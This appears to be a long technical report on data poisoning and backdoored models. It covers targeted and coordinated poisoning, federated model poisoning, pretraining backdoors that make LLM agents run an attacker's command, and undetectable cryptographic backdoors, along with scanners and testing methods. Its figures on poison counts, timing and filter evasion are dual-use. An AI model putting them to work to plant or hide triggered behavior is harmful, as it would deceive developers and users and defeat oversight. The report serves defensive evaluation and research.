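All these limits concern a model's error over its whole range of inputs, but an attacker may care about only one input. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so changing the answer for one of them moves the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Rolnick and colleagues' 91% is an average over all the test images, and their random labels favored no particular image. They also state that they assumed non-adversarial noise. Their experiment therefore provides no evidence about how many labels an attacker would have to choose to change the model's answer for one image.

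In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) give the example of a loan applicant who can change part of a bank's training data and wants one application approved. In their model, the adversary knows the target record, but the learner doesn't. They proved that the lowest error a learner can guarantee is then proportional to $d\beta$, even when one of the available rules is perfectly correct. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the rules are by the largest number of inputs to which they can assign every possible combination of answers.

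The factor $d$ arises because an attacker can concentrate errors where they do the most harm. Suppose the training data fall into 100 equal groups, and an attacker can change 0.5% of all the labels. Spreading the changes evenly would affect one label in 200 in each group and do almost no harm, but putting them all in the target's group would make half of its labels wrong. The calculation assumes that the groups are unrelated. If one group's labels help predict another's, a learner can use the untouched groups to correct the poisoned one.

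Poisoning is even more damaging when no available rule is perfect. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that the smallest achievable increase in error is then about $\sqrt{d\beta}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. If $d\beta$ is 1%, its square root is 10%.

Close decisions explain much of the difference. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so changing about 50 tosses is enough to reverse the majority. An attacker can therefore easily flip the answer of a learner that always follows the majority. Chornomaz and colleagues reach the best rate by using a randomized learner that shifts its probabilities gradually as the count changes.

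Hanneke and colleagues' method for the case with a perfect rule also gives each prediction a number $k$ and guarantees that the prediction will stay the same if someone replaces up to $k$ training examples. A wrong prediction can have a high $k$, because the guarantee covers only stability. But unlike an accuracy score after random label flips, the guarantee applies to each individual prediction.

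### Counting the label changes

A tester can also look for the smallest number of training labels that must change to flip one chosen prediction. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues studied this number for linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025). They proved that deciding whether the number is below a given value is NP-complete, so their program calculates an upper and a lower bound.

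In one example, changing two of about 1,400 training labels was enough to make a linear model that fits the altered labels classify the target, a handwritten 0, as a 4. A noise test that flipped two labels at random would pick that pair about once in a million tries.

The upper bound comes from finding a classifier that gives the target the wrong answer and counting the training labels it contradicts. Gupta and colleagues then changed those labels, retrained, and checked how often the target's answer changed. They did this on 15 datasets, including these:

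| Dataset | Training examples | Average upper bound | Share of labels | Target changed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 10.8 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 38.2 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Clothing, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| Movie reviews (word counts) | 6,920 | 1,758 | 25.4% | 99% |
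| Loans | 11,200 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

The small numbers at the top are the least reliable, because the definition requires only that some linear classifier fit the changed labels and get the target wrong. The bank's own training method may choose a different classifier, as usually happened with the digits.

The large numbers at the bottom have the opposite fault, because the definition counts every label that the classifier contradicts, including those a linear classifier would get wrong without any attack. For the movie reviews, the upper bound averaged 1,758 labels across 872 targets, with a standard deviation of only 24, so most of it is probably the classifier's ordinary error rather than labels that must change to alter a particular answer. An earlier method by Yang, Xu and Yu, which uses knowledge of the model and its loss function, found an average of only 67 changes on the same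 reviews, about 1% of the labels. Retraining after those changes produced the desired answer 61% of the time.

On the census data, Gupta and colleagues changed the labels that their program had selected, then flipped more at random until the total number of flipped labels was two or four times as large. The extra flips sharply reduced the classifier's overall accuracy but made the target no more likely to change. In a noise test, the random flips would have appeared to be the more serious problem.

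The lower bounds were mostly too weak to be reassuring, averaging below one label in 11 of the 15 datasets. For the census data, the program proved a bound above 500 for 5% of targets, but the median was zero. Even when the bound is high, ordinary training can leave some labels unfitted, so its answer may change after fewer label changes than the bound. Cleaning the data with a published method that corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbors didn't solve the problem. It raised the average upper bound in only two datasets and lowered it in the other 13.

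A team testing its own model can avoid both faults by retraining with its actual method and recording the smallest set of changes it finds that flips the chosen decision. An attacker might need fewer changes, because the search can miss smaller sets.

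## How coordinated poisoning works and how it is simulated

An attacker who knows which training examples to change still needs a way to change them. Mail providers, banks and AI companies collect training data from many people, each of whom usually controls very little of it. In coordinated poisoning, many entries, accounts or contributors shift the model in the same direction, though each may look harmless alone.

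### One attacker or many people

In a Sybil attack, one person opens many accounts and poses as a crowd. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) treats this as a prominent form of collusion. Many real people can also agree to change their own data in the same way.

A thousand identical false reports have the same effect on training no matter who sends them, but the sender determines which defenses work. If a mail provider counts at most ten spam reports per account, it cuts 1,000 reports from one account to ten, but it still counts one report from each of 1,000 accounts. Requiring a phone number makes 1,000 fake accounts expensive, but it doesn't stop 1,000 genuine customers who have agreed to send false reports. However, somebody has to send those customers instructions, which can leak, and some of them won't follow through. A simulation therefore has to specify the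 number of poisoned entries, the number of sources, and whether those sources are real people.

### How small a group can be

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups of real people, such as freelancers who want a job platform's model to treat them better. Members add an agreed marker to their data, along with the label they want. The more often the trained model gives that label to marked inputs, the more successful the group is. The paper describes this approach as "decidedly not adversarial", but the mathematics is the same for one attacker with an equal number of accounts.

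Let $\alpha$ be the group's share of the population and $\xi$ the share of everyone else's data that carries the marker by chance. Assume that the model has learned the most common label for every possible input. For a marked input $x$, the group supplies an amount $\alpha\,q(x)$ of the training data, where $q$ describes how the group's marked inputs are distributed. Everyone else supplies $(1-\alpha)\,p(x)$. The group can lose only on inputs where the others supply at least as much, which means

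$$q(x) \le \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,p(x).$$

Adding up $q$ over those inputs gives the chance of failure, which is at most $\xi(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. The success rate $S$ therefore satisfies the bound that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give as a simplified version of the theorem:

$$S \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi.$$

If 1% of ordinary data carries the marker, a group must make up about 9.1% of the population to be sure of 90% success. It needs about 1% if the marker appears in 0.1% of the data, and about 0.1%, or 1,000 people in a million, if the marker appears in 0.01%. As with Kearns and Li's limit on malicious noise, only the disputed inputs matter, and few genuine examples are among them when the marker is rare.

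The experiments used almost 30,000 resumes from a freelancing platform, and a language model tagged the resumes with ten computing skills. Across more than 2,000 training runs, the group achieved near-perfect success by altering fewer than 100 resumes when it could change both the text and the label. When it could change only the text, it needed to alter a few hundred.

Hardt and colleagues then gave random labels to part of the remaining data. The more labels they randomized, the fewer coordinated resumes the group needed, because random labels weaken the genuine patterns that compete with the marker. A developer who flips labels at random and sees little loss of accuracy would miss this effect.

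The simplified bound assumes that the model is based on perfect information about the data and that the platform filters nothing. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) drops the first assumption and gives guarantees for a finite number of users. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) covers several groups acting on one model, where success also depends on whether the groups want the same label.

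### Counting documents instead of shares

If the marker never appears in ordinary data, $\xi$ is zero and the bound implies that a group of any size will succeed. Real models need more than one example to learn something, though. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) measured how many poisoned examples language models need, in what were then the largest experiments on poisoning during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

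They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. With three random seeds for each combination, this came to 72 models.

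The poisoning was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a certain trigger appeared in the text and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the result by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and regarded an increase of 50 as a noticeable breakdown. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough. The 13-billion-parameter model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model trained on its standard amount of data, yet the effect was similar and emerged at a similar stage of training.

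Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so in a dataset of $T$ tokens a share $s$ corresponds to

$$n = \frac{sT}{1{,}680}$$

documents.

| Training data | Documents in a 0.1% test | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens | about 3,600 | 0.007% |
| 12 billion tokens | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
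| 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

A tester who fixes the share at 0.1% simulates an attacker with 43 times as many documents on the largest dataset as on the smallest. Both tests use far more than 250 documents, so neither would show that 250 are enough. But if a team tries to save money by testing the share that worked on the large dataset, 0.00016%, on 6 billion tokens, it will insert only about six documents. The attack will almost certainly fail, and the team may wrongly conclude that the large model is safe too.

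Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack required about the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

The figure of 250 may not hold for every model or behavior. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, gibberish is easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not put the pretrained models through realistic safety training. In a smaller experiment, they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German at a trigger. About 100 corrective examples then cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia, an open model. But those examples directly opposed the planted behavior, and developers can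 prepare them only for behaviors they have thought of.

### Entries that look normal one at a time

Developers often try to remove poison by filtering out unusual training entries. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five such filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). The filters stopped every existing attack the researchers tried, but those attacks were not designed to evade them.

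The filters failed against coordinated poison because they compare each entry with the rest of the data, including the other poisoned entries. A filter that removes entries with no close neighbors will catch a single strange entry but may keep several that resemble each other, since each makes the others look less isolated. Koh and colleagues concluded that such filters are "well-suited to detect independently-generated anomalous points", as random noise would produce, but that a defense against poisoning has to account for entries that an attacker has placed together.

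With the data filters running, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a movie-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The conditions were severe, since the simulated attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and the models were simple linear classifiers. Even so, a team has to test a data filter against an attacker who knows about the filter, as it would test a defense against adversarial inputs.

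Inspecting a whole batch of data can also miss the effect if the inspection leaves out the data that the batch will join. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data strengthened the effect of poison, although developers generally expect clean data to dilute it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on 5,000 poisoned examples associated with answering in German when a certain name appeared. No example contained a German word, and the model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 clean examples to the same 5,000, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name and to none of the others. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

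Clarke and colleagues saw something similar in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. On digits they had not poisoned, the planted error appeared in 9.8% of test images with the trigger. Adding 9,000 clean training images raised this to 60.5%. They suggest that the clean examples help the model learn which feature goes with the planted behavior.

The language experiments covered only fine-tuning, on two small models, with poison the researchers had made themselves. With enough poisoned examples, one model learned the behavior without any clean data, and some kinds of clean data weakened the effect. Still, a team that buys training data from a supplier can't rely on a test of that data alone and has to train on the mixture it will actually use.

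### What a simulation has to vary

A simulated attack with only one setting can easily give the wrong impression. At a minimum, the tester should vary these five things:

| Variable | Settings to compare | What one setting could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entries | Fixed counts as well as fixed shares | An attack that needs the same number of entries in a dataset of any size |
| Number of sources | The same entries from one account and from many | Limits per account that stop only the first |
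| Placement | Entries spread over the data and entries concentrated in one group of records | Harm to one group that barely changes overall accuracy |
| Timing | Poison early, late and throughout training | Later clean training that weakens the effect |
| Data checks | Each check off, on, and known to the simulated attacker | A filter that stops only attackers who ignore it |

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, the attack's success depended heavily on when the poisoned examples appeared. If they all came at the beginning, enough clean training afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero. The attack worked when they all came at the end, provided there were at least 100. Even then, it was much less successful if the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model, declined during training, as it often does in practice. For GPT-3.5-turbo, changing only the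 learning rate moved the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success between 20 and 90. A result from one training schedule may therefore not apply to another, so a team should run the simulation with the schedule it uses in production.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring not only the attack success rate but also performance on clean data, the amount of poison required, how long the effect lasts under further training, and how easily a person or program could detect the poison. A useful control is to replace the coordinated entries with an equal number of random errors. If the model fails with the coordinated entries but not with the random errors, the coordination caused the failure.

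### Participants who collude in federated learning

In federated learning, many phones, banks or hospitals train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the participants. Each trains it on local data and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them. It never sees the data, so it can't inspect individual entries. A malicious participant can poison its local data or write a harmful update directly. Researchers call the second attack model poisoning.

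*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defenses, describes how the attacks have developed. In one early attack, malicious participants send random numbers as their updates. Defenses that discard or outvote unusual updates handle this well. Later attacks keep each harmful update within the normal spread of honest ones, and some assume that the malicious participants share their data and updates. A defense that has passed only the random-number test has therefore been tested against one of the easiest attacks in the literature.

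Many of the stronger attacks assume an attacker with enormous resources. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that published attacks let the attacker control up to 25% of participants, which would be 250 million phones for a phone keyboard with a billion installations. They consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into devices and keeping control of them. They argue that an attacker with that much access could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead.

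They allowed the compromised participants to collude, and measured how far an attack could lower the model's overall accuracy within those limits. With plain averaging, poisoned data reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning reduced it to 82.9%. On Purchase, another standard dataset, poisoned data had almost no effect, but model poisoning by one participant in 10,000 cut accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%, a large loss for so few attackers. For a third dataset, of handwritten characters, the paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures. A simple defense that limits the size of each update, however, kept the loss to one point or less on all three datasets.

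Much of this resilience comes from how the server chooses participants. If 0.1% of participants are compromised and the server picks 50 at random in each round, about 95% of rounds ($0.999^{50}$) will include no compromised participants.

Shejwalkar and colleagues are even less worried about small federations of organizations, such as banks training a shared fraud detector. They found that poisoned customer data had no effect there. They dismissed model poisoning without testing it, because the participants are under contract and maintain their systems professionally. It is reasonable to think this makes an attack unlikely, but they didn't measure how much damage one compromised bank could do.

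Their experiments also covered only attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors or attacks on chosen inputs. The share of compromised participants is a sensible measure for attacks on overall accuracy, since the server averages participants' updates. It is less clearly suitable for planted behaviors, given what Souly and colleagues found about document counts. In a simulation with 1,000 participants, 0.1% is one participant, who has nobody to collude with, while in a deployment with a billion it is a million devices. A tester interested in planted behavior should therefore vary the number of malicious participants as well as their share.

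Later researchers have questioned the limits. *XFED* (2026) argues that malware or a compromised software update could reach a significant number of devices, and that those devices wouldn't need to communicate with each other to do harm.

### Attempts and effects outside the laboratory

Spam filters learn partly from users who mark messages as spam or as legitimate, so a spammer with many accounts can mark their own mail as legitimate to influence the filter. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that Gmail had faced at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. His account is good evidence that people attempt coordinated poisoning, but it doesn't measure how much extra spam reached inboxes. Koh and colleagues measured an effect on a spam filter, but in an experiment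 on old emails from the energy company Enron, not on a filter in use.

There is stronger evidence that an attacker could poison a language model's training data than that anyone has changed a major model this way. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training dataset. Making this estimate did not require carrying out the attack.

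In January 2026, the technology news site *The Register* reported that a group of people who said they worked in the AI industry had launched Poison Fountain, a campaign to damage language models. The group asked website owners to add links that would lead AI companies' data-collecting programs to faulty code. It was open about its purpose and cited the 250-document result as inspiration.

The report documented the campaign's launch but no effect on any model. To establish an effect, someone would have to show that AI companies collected the code, that it survived their filters, and that a model trained with it wrote worse code than one trained without it. The 250-document result can't substitute for this evidence, because Souly and colleagues planted one response to a rare trigger, while general faulty code has to compete with a vast amount of working code on the same subjects.

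## Why a model with a backdoor passes ordinary tests

A backdoor changes what a model does only when an input contains the backdoor's trigger. A fraud detector with a backdoor might approve any payment that has a certain combination of values and score every other payment normally. Its accuracy on clean data and its score on random-noise tests can match those of a model without a backdoor, because both tests use inputs that almost never contain the trigger.

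### How often a random test includes the trigger

Suppose one ordinary input in a million happens to contain the trigger. The chance that 100,000 randomly chosen test inputs all lack it is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905,$$

so the test misses the backdoor about 90% of the time. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once takes about three million inputs.

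Even if a test happens to trigger the backdoor, the tester may not notice. A detector that is 99.9% accurate makes about 3,000 ordinary mistakes on three million inputs, and the backdoor adds only one or a few more.

A trigger can also be rarer than one in a million, since an attacker can choose one that never occurs in ordinary data. Random noise is unlikely to produce it. If the trigger is an exact value in each of four fields, and the noise gives each field one of 100 values with equal probability, only one noisy record in 100 million will contain it on average. A gradient-based search may do no better, because if the model responds only to the exact trigger, its outputs don't show whether the search is getting closer.

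### A backdoor that survived clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in language-model agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens of web text, and poisoned 0.1% of that text. The planted command would let an outsider run programs on the user's machine. All later training was clean and consisted of example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers chosen for safety, and finally rewards for completing command-line tasks.

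They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare piece of text that an attacker would have to put where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text that can appear in a user's own request. They ran the finished agents 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Parameters | Ordinary text: at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary text: single try | Rare text: at least once in 32 tries | Rare text: single try |
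|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

In the same set of responses, at least one of the 32 tries contained the planted command for 92.7% of the prompts, and 50.9% of all individual tries contained it. The 92.7% figure is relevant when an attacker gets many chances and needs only one success. The 50.9% figure is the average risk on a single request, which ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across the three training runs.

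If the trigger had the same 50.9% chance of working in every prompt, the probability of it failing 32 times in a row would be $0.491^{32}$, or about one in eight billion. But it failed all 32 times in 7.3% of the prompts. The trigger must therefore work often in some prompts and almost never in others. A tester who knew the trigger but tried it in only one prompt could conclude that the model had no backdoor.

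Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. On 300 command-line prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the planted command in 0.0% of samples, at every model size and every stage of later training. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After all training, the poisoned agents got the first part of the command right on 67.2% of the command-line prompts, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. With only 300 prompts, chance can easily produce a difference of that size.

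When Hu and colleagues replaced the rare trigger with a harmless identifier in their 1,000 attack prompts, the agents still produced the planted command in up to 0.06% of tries, or about 19 in 32,000. These cases would be too few to notice in an accuracy score, but a program that looked for dangerous commands might have caught them.

Testing the model before the clean training could also have missed the backdoor. Just after pretraining, the ordinary-text trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on 1.3% of prompts in one 4-billion-parameter run and 85.0% in another. The average was 30.2%, and it rose to 92.0% after the first stage of clean training. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. After safety training, the average was almost unchanged at 91.3%.

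*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a similar result for a different backdoor. After further training to sort news articles, an unrelated task, the backdoored model was 91.55% accurate, compared with 91.68% for a model that started clean. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time.

The pretraining attack needed far more poison than the earlier experiments, where 250 documents were enough to plant gibberish. At a share of 0.1%, the poison came to about 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, none of the five models that Hu and colleagues tried produced the command after the clean training. With 2,500, one 4-billion-parameter model responded to the rare trigger on 1.4% of prompts. The researchers expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with size, but three small models are limited evidence for that.

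### Poisoned datasets and altered models

An attacker can also insert a backdoor after pretraining. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Poisoned data can reach a model through ordinary cooperation between developers. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* gives the example of someone contributing poisoned examples to an open-source dataset that other teams trust.

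An attacker can add a backdoor without training the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes one that researchers planted by editing fewer than ten neurons in a capable agent model. These neurons rarely activate, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. The attacker needs write access to the stored model, which a compromised account or storage system could provide, so models that a company trains itself are also exposed. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

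### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that better tests can't always find a backdoor that other tests miss. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

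Their definition compares the backdoored model $\tilde h$ with an honestly trained model $h$. Let $T$ be any test that answers 1 for "backdoored" and whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the key length $n$. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\big|$$

shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$. Here "black-box" and "white-box" describe what the tester knows about the model, not what an attacker knows.

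The first theorem covers black-box tests and applies to every training method. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers can use any such function to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model changes its answer only for inputs that carry a valid signature. If a random input passes the check with probability $2^{-128}$, a tester trying a billion random inputs a second since the Big Bang would have had roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding one that passes. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help, because old signatures can't be used to forge new ones. A tester who reads the parameters might notice the signature check, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

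The second theorem covers white-box tests, but only for a simple kind of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The dishonest company uses the agreed data and training method but tampers with the random numbers. Detecting this would require an efficient solution to certain lattice problems, such as finding unusually short vectors in a grid with many dimensions. A similar result for another one-layer network relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network. These white-box backdoors are easier to copy, since anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can work out how to alter others. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive the further training that most networks receive.

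The theorems also limit worst-case testing. If a training method always produces models with no adversarial inputs, an undetectable backdoor for that method produces a model in which every input has an adversarial version nearby. No efficient test can distinguish this model from a robust one, so none could certify a model from an untrusted supplier as robust.

The cryptographic assumptions are unproven, but as of December 2026 they have not been refuted. In a joint statement with OpenAI that month, Anthropic (2026) disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and said they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The first theorem works with any one-way function, so it doesn't depend on a particular cryptographic system. The second assumes that lattice problems are hard. Post-quantum cryptography also relies on this assumption, so the news about the standards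 indirectly supports it. The two companies describe the weaknesses as unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, so their statement doesn't settle what those papers mean for the second theorem. It also doesn't cover the planted clique problem.

These theorems concern a dishonest trainer, who has more power than someone who can only poison data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't achieve the same secrecy. If $m$ labeled examples are enough to teach a model which inputs contain the trigger, a defender with $m$ such examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the poisoned model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both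 effective and impossible to reconstruct.

The defender still has to get the examples, and a team that has never seen the trigger has none. Kaneko also assumes that the poisoned examples resemble the inputs that will later activate the backdoor, so the proof doesn't directly cover web documents that affect an agent much later.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A team can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a form of randomized smoothing, which combines the model's answers to noisy copies of each input. This works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to require a larger change.

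Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use what the defender knows about the correct answers instead. Their methods draw on an idea called random self-reducibility. For a simple illustration, suppose the correct answer is a linear function $f$, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. For any random $r$,

$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r).$$

The defender picks a random $r$, asks the model about $x+r$ and $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first, without ever asking about $x$ itself. Each question on its own is completely random, so it almost never contains the trigger, even if $x$ does. If the model is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, the result is wrong with probability at most $2\varepsilon$, and repeating this with new values of $r$ and taking the most common answer reduces the error further. The defender doesn't need to see the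 model's parameters. But the method requires a known mathematical relation between correct answers, and nobody knows of one for detecting fraudulent payments.

More training is easier to try, but the agent experiments show that it can achieve little. A dishonest supplier can also prepare for it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network, with one extra layer, so that standard gradient training doesn't change it, though a customer might become suspicious of a model that never changes. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a known backdoor, then removing unknown ones by using the internal mechanisms they share with it.

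### Scanning a model for triggers

A scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) expresses this as a search for the text $m$ that does the most harm when placed before a prompt $x$:

$$m^* = \arg\max_m\ \text{Maliciousness}\big(\mathcal{L}(m \oplus x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the language model and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. Trying every possibility is hopeless. The agents described above have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, which gives about $3.5\times10^{15}$ sequences of just three tokens. The scanner also needs a way to recognize harmful output, which is difficult if the planted behavior is a subtle flaw in a program.

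Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for a trigger. It relies on three common features of backdoored models. These models tend to memorize the poisoned examples and can repeat parts of them, including the trigger. They often respond to partial or damaged versions of the trigger. When the trigger is present, they focus on it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and their output usually becomes much more predictable. The scanner extracts memorized text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior.

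The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that always gives the same response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six more models, whose backdoors made them write insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were as high as 21%, a test on 13 models would produce no false alarms about one time in 20, and scanning 1,000 clean models would produce about 200.

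The 88% may not carry over to other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model leaks its trigger when the backdoor responds to a topic and tone instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested only the premise of Microsoft's scanner, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that models leak less about less specific triggers.

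Other methods monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that internal features almost perfectly separated prompts with a trigger from ordinary ones in models that researchers had trained to switch languages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple detectors with an AUROC above 99%, meaning a random triggered input scores higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Such detectors may still be inadequate when triggers are rare. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 10,000 false alarms for each triggered input. An attacker who knows the detector might also train the backdoor to avoid it.

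### Checking where a model came from

The backdoor made from fewer than ten neurons is easier to find by comparing files. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's parameters broadly, while inserting this backdoor makes large changes in a few places. Pogorelec reports that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits, but needed the original parameters to do so reliably. Microsoft therefore advises teams to check each saved copy against the model it supposedly came from, before they deploy it and whenever they update it.

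This comparison can prove that nobody changed the model after its release, but not that the original was clean. In the pretraining study, the original was already poisoned. Screening the training data could help, but Hu and colleagues point out that a filter would have to catch nearly all of a very small amount of poison.

A customer who outsources training could demand a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those alone can plant a backdoor. Producing the proof would also require much more computing from the supplier than the training itself, and the proof doesn't help a customer who relies on the supplier to choose the training method.

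Because none of these checks is complete, Hu and colleagues think it's more practical to control what an agent can do by running its commands in isolation and requiring a person to approve risky ones. This works for any trigger, as long as the planted action looks dangerous. It's less useful for a fraud detector, because the planted action would be approving a payment, which the detector does routinely.

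### Planting a backdoor to test the checks

A team can test how well its checks work by planting a harmless backdoor, such as the language switch in *LLM Forensics*. One group prepares several models with backdoors and several without. Another group, which doesn't know the triggers or which models are which, runs the usual checks. The team then reports the share of backdoored models that the checks found and the share of clean models that they wrongly flagged. By these measures, Microsoft's scanner found 88% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged no clean ones.

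The first group has to confirm that each backdoor works before handing the models over. Otherwise, a failed backdoor could look like a successful defense. Hu and colleagues tried two ways of writing the poisoned documents. At the largest size, the ordinary-text trigger worked on 3.2% of prompts in 32 tries with the weaker version, compared with 92.7% with the stronger one. A team that tried only the weaker version might have concluded that clean training removes backdoors. Repeating the training also matters, because results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% over three runs with the stronger version.

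Testers also need to run the triggered prompts on clean models. In the pretraining study, these models never produced the planted command, which confirmed that the poison caused the poisoned models to produce it.

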